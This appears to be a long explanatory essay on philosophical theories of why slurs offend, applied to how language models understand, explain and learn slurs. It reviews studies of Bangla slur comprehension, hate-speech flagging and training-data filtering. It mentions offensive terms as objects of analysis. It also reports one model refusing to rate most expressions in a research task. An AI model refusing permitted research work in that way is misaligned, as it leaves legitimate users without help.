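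Elisabeth Camp proposes that a slur signals allegiance to a derogatory perspective. A perspective is a whole way of thinking about a group, so a speaker can deny one hostile belief and still hold the perspective. Camp's theory therefore accounts better than Hom's for speakers who say "but I don't think they're inferior". Jeshion reports an objection from Stojnić and Lepore that slurs also bring to mind who coined them, who had power over whom, and even how the words sound. If Camp built all of that into the perspective, every disagreement about how much a slur hurts would become a disagreement about what it means. Geoffrey Nunberg suggests a looser connection, in which choosing the slur over the ordinary word signals that the speaker belongs with a bigoted group. But speakers can usually cancel what their choice of words suggests by saying more, and it is much harder to make a slur less offensive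 that way.

Bare quotation, as when a lexicographer writes "Boche" at the head of an entry, does not normally send any of these signals. Content theorists therefore need a second explanation for any offence the entry causes. The simplest is that a quoted word reminds readers of its meaning.

### Taboos, histories and associations

Anderson and Lepore's own explanation was prohibitionism, the view that a slur offends because saying it breaks a prohibition on the word. Putting a word inside a negation, a report or quotation marks can change what it contributes to the sentence, but the word still appears. If the prohibition covers any appearance of the word, these uses will still offend people who care about it. Prohibitionism therefore explains why quoted slurs offend without appealing to a hidden meaning.

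Prohibitionism is less convincing about why people prohibit slurs in the first place. People usually ban a word for a reason, and they ban slurs because slurs disparage people. The offence would then seem to come from the disparagement, and the ban would follow from it. Social rules also discourage "damn" in many settings, but "damn" disparages no group, so breaking a taboo can't be what makes a word a slur. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* adds that prohibitionism explains affective offence but not moral offence, since breaking a rule about which words to say resembles a serious breach of etiquette. Prohibitionism also doesn't obviously explain why people mind a quoted slur less than a used one, unless the prohibition is stricter for use.

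Antony keeps the word-based part of Anderson and Lepore's view but drops the prohibition, arguing instead that a word's history makes it a slur. Typically, outsiders gave the name to a group while dominating or oppressing it, and people who approve of that relationship have gone on using it. Listeners take offence because they recognise that the word has this kind of history. This explains how a respectable word can become offensive while referring to the same people. A 1968 *Newsweek* poll found that more than two thirds of Black Americans still preferred an older name for their group, which activists had begun to attack as implying inferiority. By 1974 most preferred "Black", and newspapers dropped the older word during that decade. The example doesn't rule out other theories, because a word's associations can change along with its reputation.

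The pejorative tone account centers on a word's associations. "Tone" is the philosopher Gottlob Frege's term for what a word brings to mind beyond what it states. "Cur" and "dog", for instance, can describe the same animal but suggest different things about it. LePore and Stone (2018), in *Slurs and tone*, argue that slurs may offend through their effects on listeners' imaginations, not through anything they communicate. Encountering a slur can start a train of thought that arouses objectionable states of mind. The account fits the fact that competent speakers disagree about which of two slurs is worse, since people bring different experiences to the same word. On this account, a slur can also offend when quoted, because quotation marks don't prevent listeners from making those associations.

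Nearly every word has associations, many of them unpleasant, so a defender of the tone account has to explain which associations make a word a slur and why a speaker who evokes them has wronged anybody. The account also ties the associations to the slur itself, which Lepore later considered a mistake.

### Putting the sting in the sound

Lepore now argues, with Stojnić, that the associations attach to a slur's articulations, the sounds and spellings that express it, rather than to the word or its meaning. They call this the Articulation Account. The same sound or spelling sets off the same associations whether the slur is negated, reported or displayed alone on a page. Like the tone account, the Articulation Account allows the associations to vary between people and over time.

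Their main reason for moving from words to articulations is that unrelated words can offend if they look or sound like slurs. Jeshion recounts two of their cases. In 1999, a white aide to the mayor of Washington, D.C. described a budget with an old English word for "stingy" that resembles the n-word but has a different meaning and origin, and a Black colleague complained. In 2020, a professor at the University of Southern California gave a lecture on filler words such as "um". He said the Mandarin equivalent, which sounds like the n-word, and a group of students said that hearing it had caused them pain.

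The Mandarin case matters most to Stojnić and Lepore because the professor had explained beforehand which word he was about to say and in which language. He had neither used nor quoted a slur, so the pain can't have come from a slur's meaning or from breaking a ban on one. The same Mandarin word doesn't hurt in writing. They also describe an Australian advertisement in which doughnuts replaced two letters of "congratulations", and part of the word happened to match a racial slur. The company withdrew the advertisement and apologised. Stojnić and Lepore compare these cases with one in Canada, where toy pandas in Christmas crackers bore a Buddhist good-luck symbol, the mirror image of the swastika. The manufacturer recalled the pandas after public outrage.

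Their other evidence comes from comparing different written forms of the same word. Readers recognise "mudbl\*\*d" as the same word as its full spelling, but the masked form usually offends less. In historical Chinese, writers could choose among characters with the same pronunciation for the names of certain peoples, and "Yao" was offensive only in a form that included a component meaning "beast". Stojnić and Lepore argue that if the offence came from the word, the spelling should have made no difference.

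The Chinese example is weaker than it looks, because a component that means "beast" plausibly adds an insult of its own. A content theorist can therefore say that the offensive spelling conveys more than the inoffensive one. The masked spelling is harder to explain this way, because the asterisks add no insult and hide nothing from the reader. But they show that the writer is reluctant to print the word, and that reluctance might soften the effect whether or not the missing letters are offensive in themselves.

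### Objections from words and meanings

Jeshion doubts that look-alikes deserve so much weight, because outrage over them is very rare except where the slur is the n-word, and because it isn't surprising that something resembling a cause of offence sometimes offends too. Stone (2025), in *Articulations and associations*, is more sympathetic and accepts the evidence for explaining some slurs through their articulations.

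Many words that sound like slurs are inoffensive. Hom lists several short English words that closely resemble a slur for Chinese people but remind nobody of it. A word that sounds harmless can also carry a racist message. Some American racists have used "Monday" as a code word for the n-word, which it doesn't resemble in sound or spelling. Stojnić and Lepore could say that "Monday" picks up bad associations among people who know the code, but someone who has just learned the code can take offence before any habit has formed, simply by knowing which word "Monday" stands for.

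Hom also objects that the account predicts too little. If the effect of an articulation depends on everything in the listener's history and circumstances, it may depend even on whether the listener is hungry, so the theory can explain any reaction after the fact. It also doesn't distinguish slurs from words like "bald", which have unpleasant associations too. Stojnić and Lepore can reply that the associations of slurs share roots in a particular history of oppression. This reply narrows the account, but it brings back the kind of history that Antony attributes to words.

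Antony asks why a sound would have bad associations unless people recognised it as a certain word. Listeners can recognise a word too quickly to notice themselves doing it, so even if a slur seems to hurt instantly, that doesn't show that the sound alone causes the hurt. Suppose a friend tells Hermione, "Draco called you a you-know-what." Antony expects her to react much as she would if the friend had said the word, even though she hasn't heard it. The example may conflate two reactions. Hermione has good reason to be morally offended by Draco, but it is less clear that "you-know-what" would give her the jolt that "mudblood" would.

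The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser once lit his pipe on the way out of a New York subway station, and a policeman told him that if he let Morgenbesser do it, he would have to let everyone do it. "Who do you think you are, Kant?" Morgenbesser replied. The officer, who seems to have heard an obscenity, took him to the police station, where a colleague had to explain the categorical imperative. Antony suggests that an officer who understood the joke straight away might have laughed. If so, the offence depended on which word the officer thought he had heard. The students in the Mandarin lecture, by contrast, were given an explanation before they heard the word and were still offended.

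These cases are consistent if judgements about wrongdoing depend on the word a speaker means, while some emotional reactions depend on the sound. But the sound need not act independently of the slur in the Mandarin case. A listener who knows a word is Mandarin can still be reminded of the English slur, just as a quotation can remind a listener of a meaning that the speaker isn't applying to anyone. Stojnić and Lepore have shown that listeners can feel a slur's sting even when the slur doesn't occur, but not that its meaning and history play no part in causing that reaction.

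The Articulation Account has most trouble explaining disparagement. Antony imagines a speaker whose accent makes an intended slur unrecognisable. Stojnić and Lepore compare the attempt to a punch that misses: the target may blame the attacker but won't feel the blow. Antony thinks a target who learned what the speaker was trying to say would be just as offended as if the word had come out clearly. Jeshion's case of the man who doesn't know the slur is even harder for Stojnić and Lepore to explain, because the speaker pronounces it perfectly. The man has no associations with the sound, so on their account the word should not sting, yet the speaker still seems to have disparaged him.

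Reclaimed slurs create a similar problem. Members of a targeted group may say a slur to each other with affection and still take offence when an outsider pronounces it the same way. Stojnić and Lepore hold that speakers can turn a slur's associations to new purposes, and note that people debate whether one pronunciation of the n-word is easier to reclaim than another. But Antony points out that when the pronunciation is identical, the difference must lie in what listeners know about the speaker. Hom argues that outsiders are at a disadvantage because listeners suspect they may be using reclaimed language as a cover for the ordinary slur.

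### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most over masked spellings and innocent look-alikes. The table gives the most natural prediction of each account, though defenders haven't discussed every case and could add further mechanisms. "Sting" means the offence felt by a reader who would normally mind the slur.

| Account | Slur in quotation marks | Slur masked with asterisks | Innocent look-alike | Slur in a language the reader does not know |
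|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content theory, with meaning as the only source of offence | No sting, because the meaning is inert | Same as the full spelling, if the reader recognises the word | No sting | No sting, but a speaker who uses it still disparages its targets |
| Content theory, with meaning also able to act on the reader's mind when quoted | Some sting, usually less than in use | Some sting, if the reader thinks of the meaning | Some sting, if it reminds the reader of the slur | No sting, but a speaker who uses it still disparages its targets |
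| Prohibitionism | Sting, if the prohibition covers quotation | Little or none, if the prohibition allows masking | No sting, because nobody has prohibited the word | No sting, unless the reader learns that the word is prohibited |
| Pejorative tone | Sting, because the word keeps its associations | Sting, if the reader recognises the word | No sting, because no slur has occurred | No sting, because the reader has no associations with it |
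| Antony's account, based on a word's history | Sting, once the reader recognises the word | Sting, once the reader recognises the word | Sting if the reader mistakes it for the slur, usually ending with the mistake | No sting until the reader learns what the word is |
| Articulation Account | Sting, because the spelling is present | Less sting or none, because the spelling has changed | Sting, if the resemblance is close enough | No sting, unless it resembles a slur the reader knows |

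## Understanding and explaining a slur without using it

Most people who would never call anyone a Boche still know what the word means, and developers want language models to understand slurs without using them too. One influential theory of meaning seems to rule this out. It holds that understanding a slur requires a readiness to reason as a bigot does, so anyone who rejects the bigot's reasoning cannot properly understand the word.

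### Does understanding "Boche" require prejudice?

The theory is inferentialism, which holds that to know what a statement means is to know what would justify making it and what follows from accepting it. The British philosopher Michael Dummett applied this idea to "Boche" in 1973. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his account as a pair of rules, in a form that the philosopher Timothy Williamson later gave them:

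- Introduction rule: x is a German. Therefore, x is a Boche.
- Elimination rule: x is a Boche. Therefore, x is cruel.

Someone who follows both rules can infer "Klaus is cruel" from "Klaus is a German". Neither sentence contains "Boche", but speakers had no rule leading from one to the other before the slur entered the language. Dummett said that adding such a word produces a non-conservative extension of the language, meaning that speakers can draw conclusions in their old vocabulary that they could not draw before.

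Robert Brandom, an American inferentialist, used the example of "Boche" to explain why people refuse to say the word. Suppose someone thinks that being German is no reason to call a person cruel. That person can't say "There are no Boches", because by the introduction rule this would mean that there are no Germans. They also can't say "There are Boches, but they aren't cruel", because the second half denies what the first half commits them to. They can only refuse to use the concept. Paul Boghossian drew a stronger conclusion, that people have the concept only if they are willing to reason by both rules.

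If understanding the word requires having the concept, anyone who rejects the rules for using it can't understand the people who follow them. Training a model never to infer character from nationality would then also train it not to understand "Boche".

Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, argued that inferentialists make implausible claims about what it takes to understand such words. In another paper he offered himself and Boghossian as counterexamples. Both know exactly what xenophobes mean by "Boche", and neither is willing to infer that Germans are cruel. Xenophobic abuse offends people, he wrote, "because we understand it, not because we fail to do so". McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, sets out the argument in steps:

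1. Some people who reject the rules for "Boche" understand statements that contain it.
2. Anyone who understands such a statement can have thoughts that involve the concept.
3. Anyone who can have such thoughts possesses the concept.
4. Therefore some people who reject the rules possess the concept.

Recanati denies that understanding a word is enough for having the concept it expresses. Even if he is right, a developer has little to worry about. His objection doesn't affect the first step, because people would still understand "Boche" without accepting the rules, and comprehension requires no more than that.

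McCullagh accepts Williamson's argument but thinks inferentialists can keep most of their view. Their rules apply to thoughts of the form "x is a Boche", in which the thinker applies the concept to someone. They don't cover "John thinks that Klaus is a Boche", in which the thinker uses the concept only to specify what John thinks. Someone who rejects the rules may therefore be unable to think the first kind of thought but still able to think the second. McCullagh tentatively suggests that understanding the slur might require a different sort of inference, from "John believes that Klaus is a Boche" to "John believes that Klaus is cruel".

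This version of inferentialism suggests a reasonable test for a language model. Given the soldier's letter, a model that understands "Boche" should be able to predict how the soldier expected a German prisoner to behave, without itself expecting the prisoner to behave that way. In its reply, the model would do better not to copy the form of McCullagh's example, because reporting that John thinks Klaus is a Boche still uses the slur, as indirect speech generally does. "John despises Klaus for being German" gives nearly the same information without it.

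Dummett's rules may not describe "Boche" correctly. Hornsby (2001), in *Meaning and uselessness*, imagines an Englishwoman in 1950 who says that the couple moving in next door are Boches. She hardly seems committed to the claim that these two people are cruel, though she might at most be implying that they belong to a cruel nation. Hornsby doubts that anyone could write out the consequences of every slur. A rough list would miss the differences between slurs, while a detailed one would credit speakers with an ideology that many of them have never thought about, since people can easily pick up a slur without it. Williamson objects to the introduction rule because someone could grow up hearing "Boche" but never "German". This speaker could know that the word was xenophobic abuse without being able to follow a rule that starts from "x is a German".

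Inferentialists could respond by giving "Boche" the same rules as "German", an option that McCullagh finds in Whiting's *Conservatives and racists* (2008). People who reject the prejudice could then accept every rule for the word. But the rules would no longer explain why anyone refuses to say it, and that explanation was what attracted inferentialists to the example. The contempt would have to come from something else, and the rival theories of offence disagree about what.

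### Words that are intelligible but useless

Hornsby calls slurs "useless" to people who reject them, because they understand the words but have nothing they want to say with them. An adult may feel too old to call a film "wicked" but can still agree with a teenager who does. Someone who rejects a slur can't agree in this way, because they can't endorse anything that speakers do with it.

People also understand but refuse to use some words that aren't slurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* mentions "lewd" and "chaste", which many people find objectionable because they reject the sexual morality behind them, and "blasphemous", which atheists may reject for similar reasons. It adds that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. The words people are willing to use are a poor guide to what they know, and the same is true of a model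 that declines to write a word.

One way of stating meanings is a problem for people who won't use slurs, because it uses the word it explains. Many philosophers explain a sentence by giving the conditions in which it is true, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The equivalent for the slur is "'Klaus is a Boche' is true if and only if Klaus is a Boche", which mentions the word in the first half and uses it in the second. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka observes that even sentences like this, which only state a meaning, seem to express hostility. Hornsby is content to leave slurs out of theories that state meanings this way. Whiting (2007), in *Inferentialism, Representationalism and Derogatory Words*, objects that people plainly understand slurs, so a theory that omits them can't be a full account of understanding. Whiting adds that Dummett's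 rules avoid the problem, because a philosopher who states them only mentions the slur.

Hornsby also doubts that a definition can capture what a slur adds to its neutral counterpart. A speaker can use the same word to insult a German, unwittingly snub a friend of Germans, or show solidarity with another bigot, and "condemns Germans" doesn't describe all of these acts. Hornsby compares using a slur to making a gesture while saying the neutral word, and thinks that only the word itself provides the outlook from which its uses make sense. Whiting replies that a definition can name a broad attitude, such as derision or hostility, while the circumstances determine which act the speaker performs.

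Whiting's reply seems good enough for explaining a letter. A reader who learns that "Boche" means a German and conveys hostility can usually work out the rest from what the soldier wrote. But that requires reading the sentence, which is a separate ability from knowing the definition, and a model could have one without the other.

### Grades of comprehension

Researchers can divide comprehension into several abilities and test them separately. The simplest is recognising that a word is offensive. A fair test also needs inoffensive words, because otherwise a model that called every word offensive would get full marks.

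Knowing that a word is abusive is separate from being able to name its target. The children whom Antony heard shouting the n-word at a summer camp knew that it was abusive but apparently not whom it was about. The traveller who took "Boche" for the normal French word for Germans knew whom it was about but not that it was abusive. A marker would usually accept a slur's neutral counterpart as the right name for its target, but Foster (2024) argues in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts* that the two words seem to pick out groups that overlap only partly, because the stereotypes associated with the words overlap only partly. If so, "German" is a good answer for "Boche" but perhaps not a complete one.

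Ranking words by severity requires comparing them, and researchers need ratings from people who speak the language to grade the ranking. Knowing a word's history and who may say it requires facts about the people who use it, including whether the targeted group has reclaimed it. For the great-grandchild's post, the moderator needs to be able to tell how a word is being used in a sentence.

A short dictionary entry helps with only some of this.

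| Ability | A question that tests it | What "German; slang, usually disparaging" provides |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a word offends | Is "Boche" offensive, and is "Bavarian"? | An answer for "Boche" |
| Naming its target | Whom does "Boche" disparage? | The answer |
| Ranking its severity | Was "Boche" harsher in 1915 than it is now? | Very little, because the label covers mild and severe words alike |
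| Knowing its history and who may say it | Where did "Boche" come from, and could a German say it as a joke? | Nothing, though a fuller entry would give the origin |
| Reading what it does in a sentence | Is the great-grandchild insulting Germans? | Nothing, because the entry describes the word and not the post |

Hornsby warns that dictionaries are an imperfect guide even to which words are derogatory, because this varies between periods and groups of speakers. A model has an advantage over a dictionary when its training data includes many people using the word, but a disadvantage when it includes few.

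### A test in Bangla and English

In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (August 2026), Habib, Habib and colleagues tested models on derogatory expressions in Bangla, which has far less training text than English. They collected 100 expressions covering religion, caste, class and gender, as well as sexual and anatomical abuse. Some disparage a group, while others are closer to profanity or personal insult.

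For their main test, the researchers matched 53 of the expressions with English ones of similar meaning and force. They tested both sets on five models: OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Alibaba's qwen3.7-flash. Most of these are their makers' cheaper, faster versions, and the researchers caution that flagship models might score differently. In each request, a 21-year-old student said that someone had called him the expression and asked the model what it meant. Annotators recorded whether the model explained the intended meaning and whether it repeated the expression. The researchers then repeated the test, asking for the meaning "step by step". Each version produced 265 answers, one from each model for each expression.

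| Request | Correct explanations | Answers that repeated the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla | 89.06% (236 answers) | 92.83% (246) |
| English | 96.98% (257) | 92.83% (246) |
| Bangla, step by step | 94.72% (251) | 96.23% (255) |
| English, step by step | 98.49% (261) | 94.72% (251) |

The models understood the Bangla expressions well, but not as well as the English ones. The gap was widest for gpt-oss-120b, which explained 96.23% of the English expressions and 79.25% of the Bangla ones. Idioms caused many of the failures, because models translated them word for word. Only one of the five models correctly explained a Bangla taunt about a man's anatomy, though all five explained its English equivalent.

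Asking for a step-by-step answer removed about half of the gap. DeepSeek's and Google's models then explained every Bangla expression correctly, so they must have had knowledge they hadn't used in their shorter answers. Repetition rose too, but not always in the same models as comprehension. Gpt-oss-120b explained five more Bangla expressions correctly without repeating any more of them, while gpt-4o-mini repeated one more without explaining any more correctly.

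The researchers asked the models to rate the severity of all 100 expressions. Five native speakers had rated each from 1 to 5, with substantial agreement. Their average was 2.99, while the models' was 3.88. The models also ranked the expressions differently from the native speakers, with a correlation of about 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They gave ratings near the maximum to some mild idioms that native speakers had rated 1, including a phrase meaning roughly "go trip and fall", but an average of only 3 to a graphic threat that native speakers had rated 5. Gpt-oss-120b refused to rate 78 of the 100, so its 22 ratings are weak evidence of how well it understands the expressions.

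The models also labelled as offensive 89.10% of the expressions they rated. This is weak evidence that they can recognise offensive words, because the list contained no inoffensive ones. Some of the supposed failures are debatable. No model marked the Bangla words for "disabled" or "infertile" as offensive, but the researchers presented each word alone, and whether these words are abusive depends on how someone says them.

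Habib and colleagues also varied how the expressions were spelled and how the request was framed. Changing the spelling generally made the models' explanations worse. When the researchers asked models to discuss a longer list of 501 Bangla expressions as experts on the language, the models refused only 6.57% of the time. The researchers describe this as a collapse in refusals, but they did not report how often the models refused the same list without the expert role, so the effect of the role is unknown. The share of correct explanations was lower, at 63.98%, but this may reflect harder expressions in the longer list rather than the role.

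### When naming a word counts as failure

Habib and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to react to familiar English forms instead of harmful meanings. As a result, they say, a model can understand a slur in a language like Bangla but fail to contain it. Much of their evidence is the repetition rate, and they count each repetition as a failure of containment.

The annotators marked an answer as "Use" whenever it repeated the expression from the question. But a model that tells the student "'Boche' is a contemptuous word for a German" is mentioning the word without calling the student anything. The student supplied the word and asked about it, so the answer breaks only the strictest possible rule, which forbids ever writing the word.

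The researchers use much the same distinction to defend their own paper, which prints many of the Bangla expressions. They write in their ethics statement that these appear "solely as objects of analysis". They mask the most extreme English slurs and describe graphic threats instead of quoting them. This policy is reasonable for a paper about abusive language, but a model that followed it when answering the student would have failed their containment test on most of the list.

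If repeating a slur while explaining it does not count as failure, the equal repetition rates in Bangla and English need no special explanation. Habib and colleagues reason that if Bangla were simply harder for the models, they would understand it less well but would not repeat the expressions as often as in English. However, people explaining a word usually name it, in any language, and models may have learnt the same habit. The exact match is also partly luck, because differences between the models cancelled out. Two models repeated two more expressions in Bangla than in English, two repeated two fewer, and the fifth repeated the same number in both.

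The results also do not show that safety training ignores meaning. The researchers expected that a model whose safety depended on meaning would repeat an expression less often as it understood it better. But the student wanted help with an insult someone else had used against him, so a model that understood his request perfectly would have no reason to avoid the word. It too would show high comprehension and high repetition.

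The finding about step-by-step answers needs the same correction. Asking models to answer step by step improved their explanations, but it also led them to name the expression slightly more often, by nine answers out of 265 in Bangla and five in English. A longer explanation of a word's parts will naturally mention the word, so this increase, which the researchers call a safety regression, would be one only for a developer who had banned models from writing the word at all.

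The gap in comprehension between the two languages and the errors in rating severity don't depend on how the annotators scored repetition. However, the comprehension gap rests on 53 expressions and on judgements of correctness that the team did not fully cross-check. The severity errors matter for moderation because a moderator that rates a mild idiom as more severe than a violent threat will act on the wrong post.

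There is also some evidence that models treat familiar expressions differently from unfamiliar ones. Three of the five models repeated the n-word when asked about it in English, while all five repeated the Bangla expression paired with it. The models were less cautious with the Bangla expression, even if every answer only mentioned the words rather than using them. However, this is only one pair, and English speakers prohibit the n-word unusually strictly, so a model proficient in both languages might sensibly treat the two differently. With the expert framing, four of the five models refused certain graphic sexual expressions, but none refused several insults about class or descent. This suggests that the models are more sensitive to sexual vocabulary than to contempt for groups. The researchers consider the dehumanising insults more dangerous, and they may be right, but the study's native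 speakers gave a phrase meaning "uncivilized barbarian" the lowest severity rating.

The study's clearest sign of a containment problem comes from a different experiment, in which pairs of models argued after each was told that the other had directed a Bangla insult at it. The models introduced 57 derogatory expressions that were not in the prompts, though this happened in only 0.68% of 3,110 conversations. Annotators would still have to check whether the models were using these expressions or mentioning them, but the models can't be defended on the grounds that the user supplied the words.

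### Giving the model a dictionary

When a model knows too little about a word, a developer can include the missing information in the request. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and tells users why it flagged a post. They took terms that Wiktionary, the volunteer-written online dictionary, labels as derogatory, vulgar or offensive, and kept those that disparage people for a group characteristic, which left 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek.

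Each entry names the groups the term targets and describes all the term's meanings, offensive and otherwise. The descriptions explain when the term offends and, where the information exists, how it became offensive and whether anyone has reclaimed it. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the descriptions from Wiktionary's definitions. Two legal experts checked all the Greek entries and a tenth of the others, and were satisfied with more than 90% of the entries they checked.

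When a post contains a listed term, the system gives a language model the post and the term's description. The model identifies which meaning of the term is present, then decides whether the term is hateful in that post and writes a short explanation. In a second process, a model judges the post without the vocabulary, which catches hateful statements that contain no listed term. If both processes flag the post, the model merges their explanations.

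This is a sensible division of work, in which the vocabulary supplies facts about the word's target and history and the model interprets the sentence. However, the entries don't rate severity, and some evaluators commented that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was. Wiktionary can also lag behind changes in reclaimed language, so some descriptions treated reclaimed uses as derogatory until the team corrected them.

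Liartis and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 tweets that human annotators had labelled. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the system flagged. Adding the vocabulary raised Claude's score from 0.84 to 0.90 in English, from 0.91 to 0.93 in French and from 0.81 to 0.83 in Greek. A much smaller open model improved from 0.67 to 0.81 in French but stayed at 0.82 in English. When Claude interpreted the entries, the vocabulary alone caught only 29% of the hateful English posts, because most of them contained no listed term that Claude judged hateful.

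The annotators rated the content of Claude's explanations 4.24 out of 5 in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek. The Greek ratings were lower partly because the system flagged more innocent posts in Greek, and a mistaken flag can't be explained very well. The smaller models rated alongside Claude also had the vocabulary, so the experiment shows that the vocabulary can improve detection, but not that it improved the explanations.

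### Can an explanation leave the word out?

The sample explanations in *Explain the Flag* include the offending term in quotation marks, much as the models in the Bangla study did. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* describes mentioning specific hateful words as customary among scholars of the subject, and Hornsby remarks that her paper would have to be "very abstract indeed" if she could not mention them. But scholars have to tell readers which word they are discussing, and a model answering a user who has just typed "Boche" doesn't have that reason to repeat it.

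For that user, a model can convey nearly everything without repeating the word:

> The soldier's word for the Germans is a French slur from before the First World War. Soldiers commonly used it, usually with contempt, though some wrote it almost out of habit. He is angry about the shelling here, so he probably means it with some venom.

This explanation covers the word's target, its rough severity and how it is used in the letter. Hornsby might object that no paraphrase captures the outlook that comes with the word. But the objection applies equally to explanations that name the word, since repeating "Boche" wouldn't convey that outlook to a reader who doesn't know it.

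The Bangla study offers some evidence that models can explain an offensive expression without repeating it. In the ordinary English test, they gave 257 correct explanations but repeated the expression in only 246 answers, so at least 11 correct explanations left it out. With one of the study's two methods of altering the spelling, the English answers included 232 correct explanations and only 120 repetitions, so at least 112 correct explanations left the expression out. Habib and colleagues attribute the fall in repetition to models failing to recognise the altered words, but that can't explain these 112 answers, since the models evidently knew what the words meant. Some of these answers may, however, have copied the altered spelling without the annotators counting it as repetition.

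Leaving the word out causes problems. If the letter contains two slurs, "the soldier's word" could refer to either. If the user has misspelled the word or confused it with a similar one, the model may need to write the correct form to clear up the mistake. Etymology is especially difficult to explain, because "Boche" comes from *alboche*, which contains it. A masked spelling such as "B\*\*\*e" would help with some of these problems if the reader can still tell which word it stands for.

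A model has to give the slur when the word itself is the answer to a question. For example, someone reading a translated memoir that says only "a rude name for the enemy" might ask what French soldiers called the Germans in 1915. This reader already has a description of the slur, so another one wouldn't help.

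## Learning from offensive text without learning to write it

A model can explain the word "Boche", or supply it when a reader asks, only if it has learned the word in training. Models learn about slurs mostly from pre-training text, which includes abusive posts as well as memoirs, novels and histories. A developer can filter out an offensive passage or train on it normally, which rewards the model for predicting every word. Selective loss is a compromise that keeps the passage in the training data but doesn't reward the model for predicting the offensive words.

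### What filtering removes

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored the pages with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those above a threshold. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages.

They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 opening passages from the web. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity. When the opening was itself toxic, this happened 87% of the time with the unfiltered model and 41% with the most heavily filtered one, whose filter had removed nearly four fifths of the text. When the models wrote without an opening, the rates were 16% and 4%.

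The filtered model also became worse at reading toxic text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The F1 score of a toxicity classifier that used the model's internal representations dropped from 0.78 to 0.73.

Filtering also made models worse at predicting harmless text. It increased the loss more for text about women than for text about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined the same problem in several other methods of reducing toxicity. A likely cause is that toxicity classifiers treat words for minority groups, such as "gay", as signs of abuse. Perspective still rated some passages by the most heavily filtered model as toxic, and 30.2% of those contained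 the word "gay". Human raters found that most of the passages with very high toxicity scores after strong filtering weren't toxic.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found a similar trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. After pre-training, they fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic language, but the models pre-trained on heavily filtered text were still the worst at identifying it. Those models also produced the least of it. The models that identified toxic language best, on every dataset, were pre-trained on text from which an inverse filter had removed the *least* toxic documents.

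Heavy filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and lowered the average score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the models may have had less text to learn from. But the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and raised the average by 1.7%, while a toxicity filter that removed 5% lowered it by 0.7%, so the kind of text removed seems to matter too. In another collection they studied, books scored unusually high for both toxicity and quality, so a filter aimed at abuse can remove a good novel with abusive characters.

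Filtering may also become less attractive as developers train with more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filters that help at small scale may eventually do worse than no filter. That work is about how capable a model becomes, however, and a developer might accept a less capable model if it is also less abusive.

Rewriting offensive passages is another option. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, an online forum notorious for racism and obscenity, to remove the toxicity while keeping any useful information. Rewriting could preserve a fact about the war from an abusive post, but if it changes "Boches" to "Germans", a model trained on the result won't learn the slur from it.

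Developers also can't easily replace abuse written by people with abuse written by a model. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found that models used a small, repetitive set of insults. Programs trained on this text to make abusive writing polite performed up to 30% worse than those trained on human writing.

### How selective loss works

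Wang and colleagues call their version of selective loss SLUNG, for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". A classifier labels each token in a document as high-risk (l = 1) or low-risk (l = 0). The model then reads the whole document as usual, but the training program uses a different loss for the high-risk tokens:

L = −Σᵢ [(1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + lᵢ f(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

For a low-risk token, only the log p term counts, which gives the ordinary loss. For a high-risk token, only f counts. In the masked variant, f is 0, so the token adds nothing to the loss whatever probability the model gives it. In the unlikelihood variant, f is log(1 − p), so the token adds more to the loss as the model gives it a higher probability.

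Suppose a document contains "The Boches fell back. The German guns went quiet", and the classifier marks only "Boches" as high-risk. After "The", the model gives "Boches" a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, the ordinary loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training reduces it by making "Boches" more likely. The masked loss is 0, so this prediction doesn't change the model. The unlikelihood loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and training reduces it by making "Boches" less likely.

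When the model reaches "German", the ordinary loss applies again. "Boches" is still in the context, so the model can learn the link between the two words as it would in ordinary training. If this raises the probability of "German" from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss on that word falls from 2.30 to 0.69. In the masked variant, training changes the model's internal representation of the slur only in ways that help it predict harmless words.

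| Treatment of the passage | Cost of "Boches" at p = 0.2 | Direct effect on the probability of writing it | Can "German" teach the model about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None, because the passage is gone | None | No |
| Ordinary training | 1.61 | Raises it | Yes |
| Masked loss | 0 | None | Yes |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.22 | Lowers it | Yes |

Masking can still make a word rarer indirectly, without ever penalizing the model for writing it. If the classifier catches every occurrence of the slur "Boches", the right answer is some other word wherever the program computes a loss. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the right answer more likely leaves less for everything else, including "Boches".

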